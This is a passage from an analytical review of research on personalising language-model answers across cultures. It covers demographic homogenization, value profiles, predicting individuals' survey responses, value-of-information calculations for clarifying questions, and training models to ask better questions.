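Conversations reduced homogenization in all seven models. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to details about the individual that override the group stereotype. If that were the explanation, the answers should also have moved closer to the person's own. GPT-5.1's alignment was 0.539 after the career conversations and 0.574 after the investment ones, both below the 0.584 it reached with no user information at all. Three other models were also worse off with either kind of conversation than with nothing. (The instructions differed between conditions too, which may account for part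 of the drop.)

This result is unsurprising because the conversations were synthetic, with GPT-5 playing the user from the same kind of demographic profile. One profile describes a 57-year-old clerical worker in Serbia. The simulated user first gives his age, job, country and education and asks how to boost his income, then asks which short certificates would raise his pay fastest. The conversation used none of the real man's survey answers, so anything in it that sounds individual, such as the request to "be straight", is GPT-5's invention and can't reveal what he thinks about religion or elections.

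The results for conversations of different lengths fit this explanation. GPT-5.1's homogenization rate was 85% after one turn of a career conversation and 81% after three, but 24% after all five. Most of the demographic details came in the first turn, so the later turns mainly added invented material. That material could move the model's answers away from the group's centre, but there was no reason to expect it to move them towards the real person.

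Zhong and colleagues also used 80 real conversations, which could contain genuine information about individuals. Answers from three of the four models again moved away from the group centres. But the researchers measured only the distance from the centre, so they can't tell whether the answers came closer to the people who wrote the messages.

In a last experiment, Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a profile with a few added statements based on the person's own survey answers, for example that the person strongly values family. Although this was real information about the individual, homogenization rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. They suggest that the statements worked as extra demographic clues. They may be right, but the result also means that we can't tell from a higher homogenization rate whether a system is stereotyping someone more or has learned something about them.

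When GPT-5.1 was given profiles, the spread of its answers within a group was only about 55% of the spread among real people. Each guess may be sensible, but a system that treats this range as the real one will greatly overestimate the chance that its default suits the next user.

### Getting the spread right

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, studied the same problem with cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology. The method estimates a shared set of answers from the pattern of agreement among respondents, giving more weight to people who agree more with the rest. It also estimates how strong the consensus is from the share of variation that a single common pattern explains. The study compared World Values Survey respondents in ten countries with ten models, each of which answered six prompts per country.

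The results varied widely by topic. On corruption, the models' consensus answer matched the human one on 80% of questions in the more ethnically mixed countries and 88% in the less mixed ones. On science and technology, the figures were only 36% and 48%. On both topics, the models agreed with each other more than people did. On happiness and well-being, they agreed with each other less than people did, especially in the less mixed countries.

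Some of the excess agreement comes from comparing sixty sets of answers from ten models, all steered towards the same country, with the answers of a whole national sample, which we would expect to vary more. The science and technology result is more worrying, because a developer might take agreement among several models as a sign that the models' shared answer is right.

Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) made simulated populations more varied in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*. They turned real respondents' answers to some World Values Survey questions into short descriptions of their values, had models answer other questions as each of these people, and averaged the results. In most combinations of model and country, this method predicted the country's average answers better than descriptions based on age, gender and education did.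 It helped most for countries with little training data, such as Ghana.

The simulated answers still varied too little. The obvious remedy is to raise the model's temperature, a setting that makes less likely answers more likely, but on a rating scale this also pulls the average towards the middle. Abels and colleagues therefore adjust the probabilities as follows:

q_k ∝ p_k^(1/T) × exp(β r_k)

Here *p_k* is the model's original probability for option *k*, *r_k* is that option's number on the scale, and *q_k* is the adjusted probability. Raising the temperature *T* spreads the answers out, and the researchers choose *β* to keep the average unchanged. The adjusted answers varied about as much as real ones.

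Abels and colleagues warn that none of this implies accurate predictions about individuals. If a country's real survey answers were shuffled at random among the respondents, the average and the spread would not change, but nearly everyone would be assigned someone else's answers.

### Predicting from a person's earlier answers

A system can predict a person's answers better if it knows how they have answered before. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compared earlier answers with demographic details and with value profiles, which are short written descriptions of what a person seems to care about. In a task about offensive chatbot conversations, a profile might include "High tolerance for offensive language" and "Narrow definition of toxicity".

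A language model writes a profile by reading some of a person's earlier ratings and summarising the values that could explain them. A separate model, the decoder, then reads the profile and a new question and gives a probability for each possible answer. The researchers trained the decoder on half of the people and tested it on the other half, using ratings that the profile writer hadn't seen. They also trained decoders that received the earlier ratings, the person's demographic details, or no information about the person instead of a profile.

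They measured how much each description helped by its usable information:

I = H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, description)

*H* is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the decoder gave to the answer the person chose. Better predictions make *H* smaller, so *I* measures how much the description improves them. Suppose the decoder gives the person's answer a probability of 0.5 without the description and 0.7 with it. In base 2, *H* falls from 1 bit to about 0.51, so the description provides about 0.49 bits.

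Earlier ratings generally provided the most information, followed by value profiles and then demographics. The best profiles preserved more than 70% of the usable information in the ratings on each of the four large datasets. Some loss is expected, since a summary can't add facts about a person and usually leaves some out. Demographics mostly gave a small improvement that could have been due to chance. The exception was OpinionQA, a survey of American opinions, where demographics contained more information than the profiles. But they included political affiliation, which is already close to an answer to a political survey.

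Grouping people can still be useful if the groups reflect their values. Sorensen and colleagues sorted raters of offensive conversations into two groups by their value profiles, which were based on how they had rated other conversations. The group alone preserved 60% of the usable information in the ratings and predicted them better than the rater's country did. When they used four groups, each cut across demographic categories almost evenly.

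### IndieValueCatalog and what followed

Personal history looked much less useful in an earlier test. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) describes IndieValueCatalog, which turns the World Values Survey answers of more than 93,000 people into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". Ten models read up to 200 of a person's statements and predicted which statements the same person had chosen on 39 other questions. Their average accuracy ranged from 55% to 65%.

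| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o, no information | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, demographics | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, 50 earlier answers | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o, 200 earlier answers | 63.5% |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0% |
| Trained Llama 3.1 8B, demographics | 67.4% |
| Trained Llama 3.1 8B, 200 earlier answers | 73.5% |
| Most common answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7% |

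GPT-4o predicted people's answers almost as well from their demographics as from 50 of their own answers, although Jiang and colleagues present the results as evidence against relying on demographics. Even with 200 answers, it did worse than a rule that always picks the most common answer worldwide. This fits Fischer and Schwartz's finding that people across countries agree on a lot.

Personal history looks much more useful in the lower rows of the table. A small Llama model trained on demographics beat the worldwide rule by 2.4 points, while one trained on earlier answers beat it by 8.5. Looking up the most similar respondents, without any language model, worked about as well. So the earlier answers contained useful information, but the models of 2024 couldn't extract it without such training.

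*ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tries to organise the answers better by prompting a model to act as 14 sociological experts, one for demographics and 13 for different areas of the World Values Survey. Each expert summarises a person's answers in its area, and the summaries together form the profile. The researchers tested this on 480 people from 12 countries.

Their headline accuracy of 90.78% is for questions whose answers were used to build the profile, so it shows that the summaries lose little information, not that the system can predict new answers. In a harder test, they removed one area, such as religion, and had the model predict the person's answers in that area from the rest of the profile. Accuracy fell to 57.4%, compared with 52.1% for IndieValueCatalog's method of listing statements. Also removing the demographic summary lowered the system's accuracy to 54.8%, so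 demographics still helped when there was no direct evidence. When the profile already covered the question, removing that summary made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues' method improved on listing statements by 13.7 points in Britain and 11.1 in the United States, but by only 1.0 in Kenya and 0.1 in Egypt, so the users whom a Western default fits worst may gain the least. The paper also didn't compare the method with the most common answer worldwide, which is a serious omission given IndieValueCatalog's findings.

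### From survey answers to advice

People rarely ask an assistant to predict their survey answers. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tested whether giving a model a description of someone's values changes its advice to them. They wrote 1,501 scenarios in which two values conflict and used the profiles of 152 Americans who had completed a 57-question values questionnaire.

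The method selects the values that matter for each request. A model rates the relevance of each of Schwartz's 19 values as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the system multiplies this rating by how important the value is to the user compared with their other values. It then puts the two values with the highest results in the prompt. An employee may care most about protecting nature, but that value is irrelevant to a dinner invitation, so it gets a rating of 0 and the system leaves it out of the prompt.

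The researchers then had another model rate how strongly each piece of advice expressed the relevant values, and calculated the correlation between that ranking and the user's own. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Information or method | Correlation with the user's priorities |
|---|---|
| No information about the user | 0.131 |
| Age, gender, political affiliation and ethnicity | 0.133 |
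| Full value profile | 0.292 |
| Values relevant to the request | 0.372 |
| Relevant values plus extra training for each value | 0.522 |

Demographics made practically no difference, even though they included political affiliation. A full value profile helped, and a short list of relevant values helped more. The order was the same with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which the researchers tested with the four prompts that needed no extra training.

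With the best method, an automatic judge's average rating for the quality of the reasoning fell from 4.0 to 3.4 out of five, while human raters' scores fell less, from 4.1 to 3.9. People also had trouble noticing the personalisation. When the prompt listed the relevant values, human readers rated those values only 0.19 points stronger in the advice on a six-point scale. Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured whether the advice reflected the user's priorities. That doesn't show whether the user got what they wanted, since an employee who values tradition may still want a two-line note.

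### Thin histories, privacy and changing preferences

A new user has no personal history. Until there is enough history, the system has to rely on a group default or ask the user.

A system can also combine the default with whatever history it has. One standard method treats the default as a number of imaginary earlier choices. Suppose 70% of the employee's group prefers the softened note, and the system counts this as ten imaginary notes, seven soft and three plain. If the employee has since chosen the plain version three times out of four, the estimated probability that they want the next note softened is

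(7 + 1) / (10 + 4) = 57%

If the system counts the default as only two imaginary notes, 1.4 of them soft, the estimate is

(1.4 + 1) / (2 + 4) = 40%

The default is 70% in both cases, but the two systems would now write different notes. The right number of imaginary notes depends on how much people in the group differ. If some nearly always want soft notes and others nearly always want plain ones, the number should be small, because a few real choices are enough to show which kind of person the user is. A system that underestimates the differences within a group will take too long to learn that someone is unusual.

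Privacy is harder to deal with. A value profile may contain guesses about religious or political views that the user never chose to share. Those guesses may be wrong because, as Sorensen and colleagues point out, different values could explain the same answers. Since profiles are in plain language, users could at least read and correct them. Poole and Jahanbakhsh argue that a system should get the user's informed consent and let them withdraw it at any time. They also warn that advice tailored to someone's values is likely to be more persuasive, and a company could use the same profile to manipulate that person.

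Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that preferences also depend on context, and that survey questions are static and abstract. An employee who has chosen the blunt version of forty emails to colleagues may still want to apologise at length to the boss, and an AI system couldn't infer that from those forty emails.

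## Deciding whether to ask a clarifying question

A single question might reveal what forty earlier emails can't, but asking about every unstated detail would exhaust the user. A sensible system weighs the burden of asking against the value of information, which is how much it expects the result to improve if it learns something before acting.

### What a question is worth

In the dinner example, the system put the probability that the employee wanted the softened note at 0.60. Suppose the right note is worth 1 to the employee and the wrong one 0. Writing the softened note without asking then has an expected value of 0.60. If the system asks and gets a reliable answer, it always writes the right note, which raises the expected value to 1, a gain of 0.40. If the employee would give up 0.1, a tenth of the value of the right note, to avoid the interruption, asking is better because the gain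 is larger than 0.1.

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write the general rule as

V(a | h) = E_o[ max_y E[U(y) | h, a, o] ] − max_y E[U(y) | h]

Here *h* is the conversation so far, *a* is the question, *o* is the user's answer and *y* is a result the system could produce, such as a particular note. *U(y)* is how much that result is worth to the user, E means an average weighted by probability, and max picks the best option. The value of a question is the best result the system can expect with the user's answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus the best result it can expect without asking. The system should ask if this value outweighs the drawbacks of asking.

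The dinner note gives different decisions under different assumptions:

| P(softened) | Value of a wrong note | Accuracy of the answer | Expected result without asking | Expected result with the answer | Gain | Ask at a cost of 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 100% | 0.60 | 1 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 0.60 | 0 | 90% | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0 | 100% | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 | No |
| 0.95 | −4 | 100% | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | Yes |

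In the 90% row, some employees misread the question or choose in a hurry. In the last row, a wrong note does serious damage, perhaps because the boss takes lasting offence. Writing the softened note straight away is then worth only 0.95 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75, so the system should ask even though it is nearly sure of the answer.

With two readings and a reliable answer, the rule reduces to asking when

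(1 − p) × (1 + L) > c

where *p* is the probability of the likelier reading, *L* is the harm a wrong note does and *c* is the cost of the question. If *c* is 0.1 and a wrong note is merely useless, the system should ask whenever *p* is below 0.90. If a wrong note costs 4, it should ask whenever *p* is below 0.98.

An unreliable answer can be worth nothing at all. Suppose the probability of the softened reading is 0.95, a wrong note is worth 0 and answers are right 90% of the time. If the employee answers "plain", the probability of the softened reading falls only to about 0.68, so the softened note is still the better bet. No answer would change what the system writes, and it shouldn't ask even if the question were free. (An assistant that asked and then ignored the reply would also be infuriating.)

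The formula can undervalue a question because it counts only the benefit to the current request. If an answer worth 0.05 today also settled the employee's next nine notes, it would be worth 0.50 in total. That assumes the employee wants the same style every time, which is doubtful if some notes go to the boss and others to friends. The formula also leaves out any further questions the system could ask before acting. Pranav M R and colleagues point out that a question of little value in itself may lead to a much better one.

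The same arithmetic can compare a question about the user's background with one about the note. If the system learns whether the employee belongs to group A (80% likely) or group B, and writes that group's usual note, which suits 70% of group A and 80% of group B, it will be right with probability

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.72

So a perfectly reliable answer about the employee's background has a value of 0.12, barely more than the penalty for asking, compared with 0.40 for a reliable answer about the note itself. Background questions are more useful when one answer settles many things, as the user's location does for dates, units and currency.

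### When a group label makes a system too sure

All of this depends on a realistic starting probability, which two common shortcuts would inflate. If the system treats every employee as a member of group A, the probability of the softened reading rises from 0.60 to 0.70. If it keeps the two groups but stores only the most popular answer in each, the probability rises to 0.80. Either way, a reliable answer still appears to be worth at least 0.20, so the system asks.

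A system that takes both shortcuts sets the probability at 1. Asking a question then appears to have no value, however much harm a wrong note would do, and four in ten employees get the wrong note.

Less extreme overconfidence also suppresses useful questions. Suppose the system believes the probability is 0.95 when it is really 0.60. It calculates that an answer would add only 0.05 and doesn't ask, although the answer would really add 0.40. After the cost of the question, it loses 0.30 on an average request. A system that makes the opposite mistake, believing 0.60 when the truth is 0.95, asks an unnecessary question and loses only 0.05. (This depends on the price of asking. If questions cost 0.3, the unnecessary question would be the worse mistake.)

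Models that rely on group labels may be overconfident, since GPT-5.1's answers varied too little within groups when Zhong and colleagues gave it demographic profiles. An overconfident model would ask too few clarifying questions, which would most hurt the users who are least like the rest of their group.

### Training a model to ask useful questions

An assistant also has to work out which missing detail matters most. In an example from Pranav M R and colleagues, a user asks for a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what kind of wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more.

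Their method trains a model to find such questions by hiding information from it. They started with unusually detailed descriptions of photographs. A language model split each description into details and wrote a yes-or-no check for each, such as "Is the car red?" The researchers then hid one to fifteen details, favouring the more important ones, and had a model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request.

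The assistant, built on a small open model called Qwen3-8B, saw only this request. It put its questions to a simulated user, another language model that had the full description but had instructions to answer only what the assistant asked. The assistant then wrote its own description of the picture, and a judge model checked how many of the hidden details it contained. The reward was the share recovered:

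reward = hidden details recovered / details hidden

In training, the assistant attempted each task 32 times. Training reinforced the behaviour in attempts that recovered more details than the average for that task, and discouraged the behaviour in attempts that recovered fewer. Most attempts include the details that are easy to guess from the request, so the assistant gets little credit for guessing them. It gets much more for asking a question that reveals a detail the other attempts missed.

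The researchers tested the untrained and trained models on 78 new descriptions. Allowed one question per hidden detail, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained one 78.2%. Without questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6%, so training improved the model's questions or its use of the answers, rather than its guesses.

Gains with a simulated user might not carry over to people, so Pranav M R and colleagues also ran a preregistered study with 76 participants and 456 sessions. In each session, a participant looked at a photograph and wrote a prompt to recreate it. The assistant asked up to fifteen questions, one at a time, and the participant could stop whenever they liked. The system then generated an image from the assistant's final description. Each participant used the trained model three times and the untrained model three times, in random order.

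| Average per session | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in the description's match | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Improvement in the image's match | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words exchanged | 195 | 267 |
| Tokens the model produced | 5,563 | 2,698 |

The first two rows show how much closer the result came to the original than the participant's first prompt did. They use cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of texts or images and equals 1 when the representations point in the same direction. Tokens are the fragments of text a model generates, including its internal reasoning, and they largely determine what a session costs.

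The trained model roughly doubled the improvement with fewer questions, less time and half the tokens. However, the similarity scores don't measure whether participants would have noticed the difference or been happier with the pictures. The advantage was statistically clear only in sessions with more than one answer, which is consistent with the questions causing it.

The trained model asked fewer questions, but participants didn't read or write less. Its questions were about 21 words longer, and their answers were about 17 words longer. All the participants were native English speakers. Someone writing in a second language might prefer five short questions to three long ones, and would already need more effort to read and answer any question.

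The experiment is better evidence about what to ask than about whether to ask. The training fixed the number of questions in advance, except in one version where simulated users ran out of patience, so the reward did not penalize asking another question. In the human study, the assistant asked a question at every turn, and the participant decided when to stop. Participants may have stopped earlier with the trained model because they felt they had said enough, as Pranav M R and colleagues suggest, but longer questions may also have tired them.

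When the researchers let the trained models decide in simulation when to stop asking questions, the models stopped too soon. Their recovery of hidden details was 7 to 13 percentage points lower than with one question per detail. Training with impatient simulated users didn't help. When tested with impatient users, the version trained that way recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the version trained with patient users.

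The study also didn't involve differences in culture. A participant who forgets the colour of the car can look at the photograph again, but an employee writing a note to decline a dinner invitation has no finished version to check, and may not know how warm they want the note to be until they see a draft. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences can be uncertain and change during a conversation.

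Rosalind Picard gave an example of differing assumptions in 1995. Arthur asks for a "city scene" and expects skyscrapers, cars and smog. Beth uses the same words but imagines landscaped greenery and colourful people. If the system asked what should be in the picture, it could tell the two requests apart without knowing anything about either person's background. But it would first have to recognize that the request was ambiguous, and a model trained mostly on pictures of Arthur's kind of city might not.

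### Recognising ambiguity and answering anyway

A model may recognise that a request is ambiguous and still not ask. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which human annotators had marked as ambiguous. Some depended on location, such as "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?", which has different answers in the United States and Britain.

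In one test, the models answered the questions, and in another they judged whether each question was ambiguous. Most recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions when judging, but when answering, they asked for clarification in at most about 5% of ambiguous cases. The two Claude models were the most likely to ask. The models almost never refused to answer.

Su and Cardie conclude that the models detected the ambiguity but didn't show it. That gap is real, but the evidence for detection is weaker than it looks. Several models also labelled more than half of the clear questions ambiguous, and a model that labelled every question ambiguous would score 100% on the ambiguous ones. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, classifying roughly 90% of the clear questions correctly but at most 27% of the ambiguous ones.

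The prompt also told the models to answer directly, which discourages questions. And for a trivia question, asking may not be the best response. An assistant can give both the American and the British dates in one sentence, which takes the user less effort than another turn of conversation. The classification had categories for answers, refusals and clarifying questions, so an answer that covered both readings could count as a direct answer. A low rate of asking therefore doesn't show how often a model silently picked one reading.

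Another of Su and Cardie's results may matter more for personalisation. When they added relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt, the models answered more accurately but asked clarifying questions even less often. The passages didn't help the models recognise ambiguous questions, and made some worse at it. Su and Cardie suggest that the models treated the extra text as a sign that the question was answerable. A stored profile or a database entry about local customs could have the same effect, giving the system enough material to write a confident answer without establishing what the user meant. Su and Cardie didn't test this, but it would be easy to check by comparing how often a system asks questions with and without the profile.

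Su and Cardie blame the way developers train models. If human raters reward answers that seem immediately helpful, training does little to encourage a model to express doubt. This explanation is plausible, but their experiments didn't compare different kinds of training. *Learning to Clarify* offers one possible remedy, a reward that can be higher when the model asks a question before answering.

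The ten models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2.5, were old by the time the paper appeared in May 2026, so the 5% figure describes earlier systems and is not a guide to current assistants. The untrained Qwen3-8B, which is somewhat newer than most of them, also rarely asked when Pranav M R and colleagues left the decision to it. But it is small, and a larger model with more training in conversation might well behave differently.

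### People often act on a presumption too

Asking about every ambiguity wouldn't make an assistant more like a human helper. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied 100 conversations between people building structures from blocks in the video game Minecraft. One player, the architect, could see the target structure but couldn't build. The other, the builder, had to rely on the architect's instructions to place the blocks.

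The conversations contained 182 clarification questions, but builders rarely asked about ambiguous references such as "the previous one". They usually assumed a meaning and started building. They were much more willing to ask about missing details, such as the blocks' colour or which direction to place them. They also checked their work afterwards with questions such as "like that?"

Madge and colleagues then gave language models the same conversations up to the relevant points. The models asked more often than people about ambiguous references and less often about gaps in the task. In 16 cases, a phrase could refer to more than one thing in the game world. The human builders asked about none of these at the time, while Llama 3.3 70B asked about five. Models designed to reason step by step, or told to do so, generally asked more questions.

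These numbers are small, and a single person judged which questions were relevant. More importantly, the instructions required models playing the builder to ask if anything was potentially unclear, whereas the human players had no such rule in front of them at every turn. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what each side asks about than of which is naturally more inclined to ask.

The value-of-information formula helps explain the builders' behaviour. Many of the ambiguities were harmless. If an architect says "that's perfect", the builder can move on without knowing exactly what "that" refers to. Some mistakes also did little harm, because the architect could see a misplaced block and correct it immediately. Presuming works better between people who share a lot of common ground, since their first guess is more likely to be right.

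But human builders sometimes wasted effort by not asking. In one game, the architect asked for "the same thing on the other side", and the builder went ahead and later had to make extensive changes. At the same point, a model generated a question about whether the architect wanted a mirror image. Asking it would have saved the builder a good deal of work.

An assistant can use the "like that?" strategy by writing a draft and inviting corrections. This works for the dinner note if the employee can tell when a sentence is too blunt or too grovelling, and they may find it easier to react to a draft than to describe the tone they want. It is a poor substitute for asking when the user can't judge the result, like the American in the earlier translation example, who couldn't have spotted an admission of fault added to a Japanese email. In such cases the assistant should ask before writing, or at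 least explain the choice in a language the user reads.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Developers have also published guidance on when a model should guess and when it should ask. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, was published by Anthropic in January 2026 and is used to train its Claude models. It says Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words to choose from, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its argument rewritten.

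They also tell Claude to consider the purpose behind a request and the user's "background desiderata", the unstated standards a good response should meet. Their example is a programmer who wants Claude to keep using the same programming language. They add that users might not mention such standards even when asked to describe their goals. A Korean employee might likewise never think to request honorific forms for the boss. An open question such as "What matters to you in this note?" could miss them, so the assistant would need a sensible default or a more specific question.

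Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and to ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity". They also warn against asking more questions than necessary during simple agentic tasks, where the model takes actions for the user. Claude has to judge what counts as genuine ambiguity, in keeping with the document's preference for judgment over fixed rules. A probability of 0.60 for the softened note would presumably qualify and 0.95 would not. But a question can still be worthwhile at 0.95 if the wrong note would do serious harm, so the decision can't depend on ambiguity alone.

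OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't cover. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the new Spec warns against both following instructions only literally and a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The worry is that such a model replaces the user's judgment with its own.

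The same passage uses the example of an angry email that the sender might later regret. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think it over, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as their decision. In the dinner invitation example, the assistant could mention that the boss might find a two-line refusal abrupt. If the employee still wants two lines, the assistant should write them, even if most people in the employee's country would prefer something warmer.

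According to Mowshowitz's summary of the Spec, a model given an ambiguous request should cover every possibility if it can, and seek clarification as needed. For the dinner request, the assistant could write both notes. The employee would get the right one without answering a question, but would have to read a few extra lines. This would often be the best response when there are two short possibilities. Two versions of a forty-page report would be a nuisance, and covering both possibilities would be impossible for an action such as sending the email.

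Both companies concede that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge this about Claude, and *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The guidance is therefore evidence of the developers' aims, and only tests can show how often a model asks when it should.

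The revised Spec also has a new subsection on using context, which covers how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz summarises it as saying that the model should adapt to this information without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of a request, and should work it in silently or naturally where possible. Silence is reasonable when the user has stated the preference and would be tired of hearing it repeated. If the system has only guessed the preference from the user's background, it should state the assumption, which takes the user less effort than answering a question.

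## Wording the question and using the answer

A clarifying question depends on the designer's assumptions as much as a default interpretation does. The system chooses which missing detail to ask about, which options to offer and how to interpret the reply, and it can get any of these wrong for a user whose background it doesn't understand. For example, an assistant that treats tone as a choice between "friendly" and "professional" won't ask a Korean employee which honorific forms the boss expects.

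Ready-made text can also influence what people write. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), 118 people in India and the United States wrote short pieces, about half of them with autocomplete suggestions. On favourite foods and festivals, the most common suggestions included pizza and Christmas. Indians accepted 25% of the suggestions and Americans 19%, but Indians edited them in slightly more of their tasks, which suggests a poorer fit. The suggestions also made the two groups' writing more alike, mostly because the Indians wrote more like Americans. A clarifying question with a short menu of answers could easily have the same effect, although this study was of autocomplete.

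For the dinner note, a bad question would be "Should this be polite or direct?" It treats politeness and directness as opposites, which they aren't in Korean or Japanese. Hardly anyone writing to a boss would choose "direct" over "polite", so the answer would reveal little about what the employee wants.

A better question would be "Should the note just thank your boss and decline, or also apologise and give a reason? If neither is right, how would you normally put it?" This wording describes what each note would contain, doesn't imply that either is rude, and lets the employee reject both. It still assumes that the employee should decline in a note, but some bosses would expect them to do it in person.

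The assistant also has to interpret the reply. "Whatever is normal" means normal in the employee's office, which the assistant may know nothing about. "A short one is fine" could be a real preference or just politeness.

### PragAlign

Zhong and Hachisuka (2026), in *PragAlign*, turned selective questioning into a procedure for drafting replies to messages:

1. One model reads the request, the incoming message and any other context, and labels each relevant fact as observed, inferred or unknown.
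2. A second model decides whether to ask a question. It can ask only one, and only if the answer could change the reply.
3. A general-purpose model writes the reply from the labelled facts and the user's answer, if there is one.

For the dinner note, the labels might look like this:

| Fact | Label | Worth asking about? |
|---|---|---|
| The invitation came from the boss | Observed | No |
| The employee wants to stay on good terms with the boss | Inferred | Probably not |
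| Whether the employee is willing to give a reason | Unknown | Yes |
| Which restaurant the boss has in mind | Unknown | No |

The "unknown" label keeps the system from filling in missing information with a confident assumption. Zhong and Hachisuka do not infer the right reply directly from a cultural label. They point out that cultural knowledge can't establish whether a recipient already knows something or whether a particular deadline is flexible.

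The first two models were trained on pairs of invented scenarios that were identical except that one left out a decisive fact. The model had to ask when the fact was missing and proceed when it was present, so it couldn't succeed just by asking whenever a topic seemed delicate.

For the evaluation, nine native Chinese speakers and three native Japanese speakers ranked three replies to each of ten scenarios in their own language, from 1 (most appropriate) to 3. One reply came from PragAlign, one from the same writing model without help ("Direct"), and one from that model with a general instruction about relationship, channel and tone ("Rule").

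| Method | Mean rank, Chinese | Ranked first, Chinese | Mean rank, Japanese | Ranked first, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.31 | 15.6% | 1.87 | 30.0% |
| Rule | 2.08 | 33.3% | 2.17 | 30.0% |
| PragAlign | 1.61 | 51.1% | 1.97 | 40.0% |

PragAlign's advantage was statistically significant in Chinese. In Japanese, the three methods didn't differ significantly.

Twelve raters are too few to establish much. The test treated the Chinese results as 90 separate rankings, although they came from only nine people. As a rough check, we can count people instead. PragAlign had the best mean rank for eight of the nine, and a result at least that good would occur about once in 1,000 tries if each person's favourite were random. It also won seven of the ten scenarios, which would happen by chance about once in 50 tries. These nine people probably did prefer its replies, but they may not be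 typical of Chinese speakers. PragAlign didn't beat the better alternative for any of the three Japanese raters, but that would happen by chance about 30% of the time.

The results don't show that Chinese and Japanese speakers want different things, because each group read replies in its own language and the writing model may have handled one language better. Only PragAlign could receive an answer to a question, so it could have facts that the other methods lacked. The study doesn't separate the benefit of those facts from the benefit of the labels.

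### How people repair misunderstandings

When people don't hear or understand something, they usually say so, and the speaker fixes the problem. Linguists call this repair. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) examined recordings of everyday conversation in 12 languages, including Mandarin, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. It found 2,053 cases of repair in 48.5 hours, about one every 1.4 minutes.

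All 12 languages had the same three basic ways of asking for a repair. An assistant could use any of them:

| Type | Example in conversation | An assistant's version |
|---|---|---|
| Open request | "Huh?" | "Could you clarify your request?" |
| Restricted request | "Who?" | "Which evening is the dinner?" |
| Restricted offer | "She had a boy?" | "Would you like to decline but suggest another evening?" |

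People tended to use the most specific type of clarification request they could. Open requests were most likely when there was noise, when people talked over each other or when the listener was busy with something else. A more specific question takes more effort to ask but less to answer, since the other person may only have to say "yes". Background noise doesn't obscure a typed message, so an assistant rarely has a good reason to make an open request such as "Could you clarify your request?"

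If a restricted offer asks the user to confirm a guess that comes from the wrong culture, the user may agree because that is easier than explaining. A restricted request, such as "How do you usually address your boss?", is better when the assistant has little idea what the answer will be.

The recordings were all of informal conversation among family and friends. Rank can also affect who uses which kind of repair. Sidnell and Vũ found this in Vietnamese conversations in Hanoi (*On the division of labor in the maintenance of intersubjectivity*, 2024). Vietnamese speakers usually refer to themselves and each other by terms such as "elder sister" and "younger sibling", so their words show who is senior. Of 18 repairs that began with an interjection such as "huh?", 13 went from a senior speaker to a junior one and only two the other way. Juniors more often repeated what the senior had said and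 asked for confirmation, which spared the senior most of the work. The sample was only 96 repairs from five recordings, but Sidnell and Vũ cite research from the 1980s that found a similar pattern in Samoa.

### Confusion and face

One possible reason for this pattern is that admitting confusion can threaten someone's "face", roughly their public standing. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson proposed a way to estimate how threatening an act is, which Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, summarises as

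W = D + P + R

*W* is the weight of the threat, *D* the social distance between speaker and hearer, *P* the hearer's power over the speaker, and *R* how serious an imposition the culture considers the act. Brown and Levinson meant the sum as an approximation. By this account, asking a boss "What do you mean?" is riskier than asking a friend. By asking, the employee admits to not understanding and may imply that the boss was unclear.

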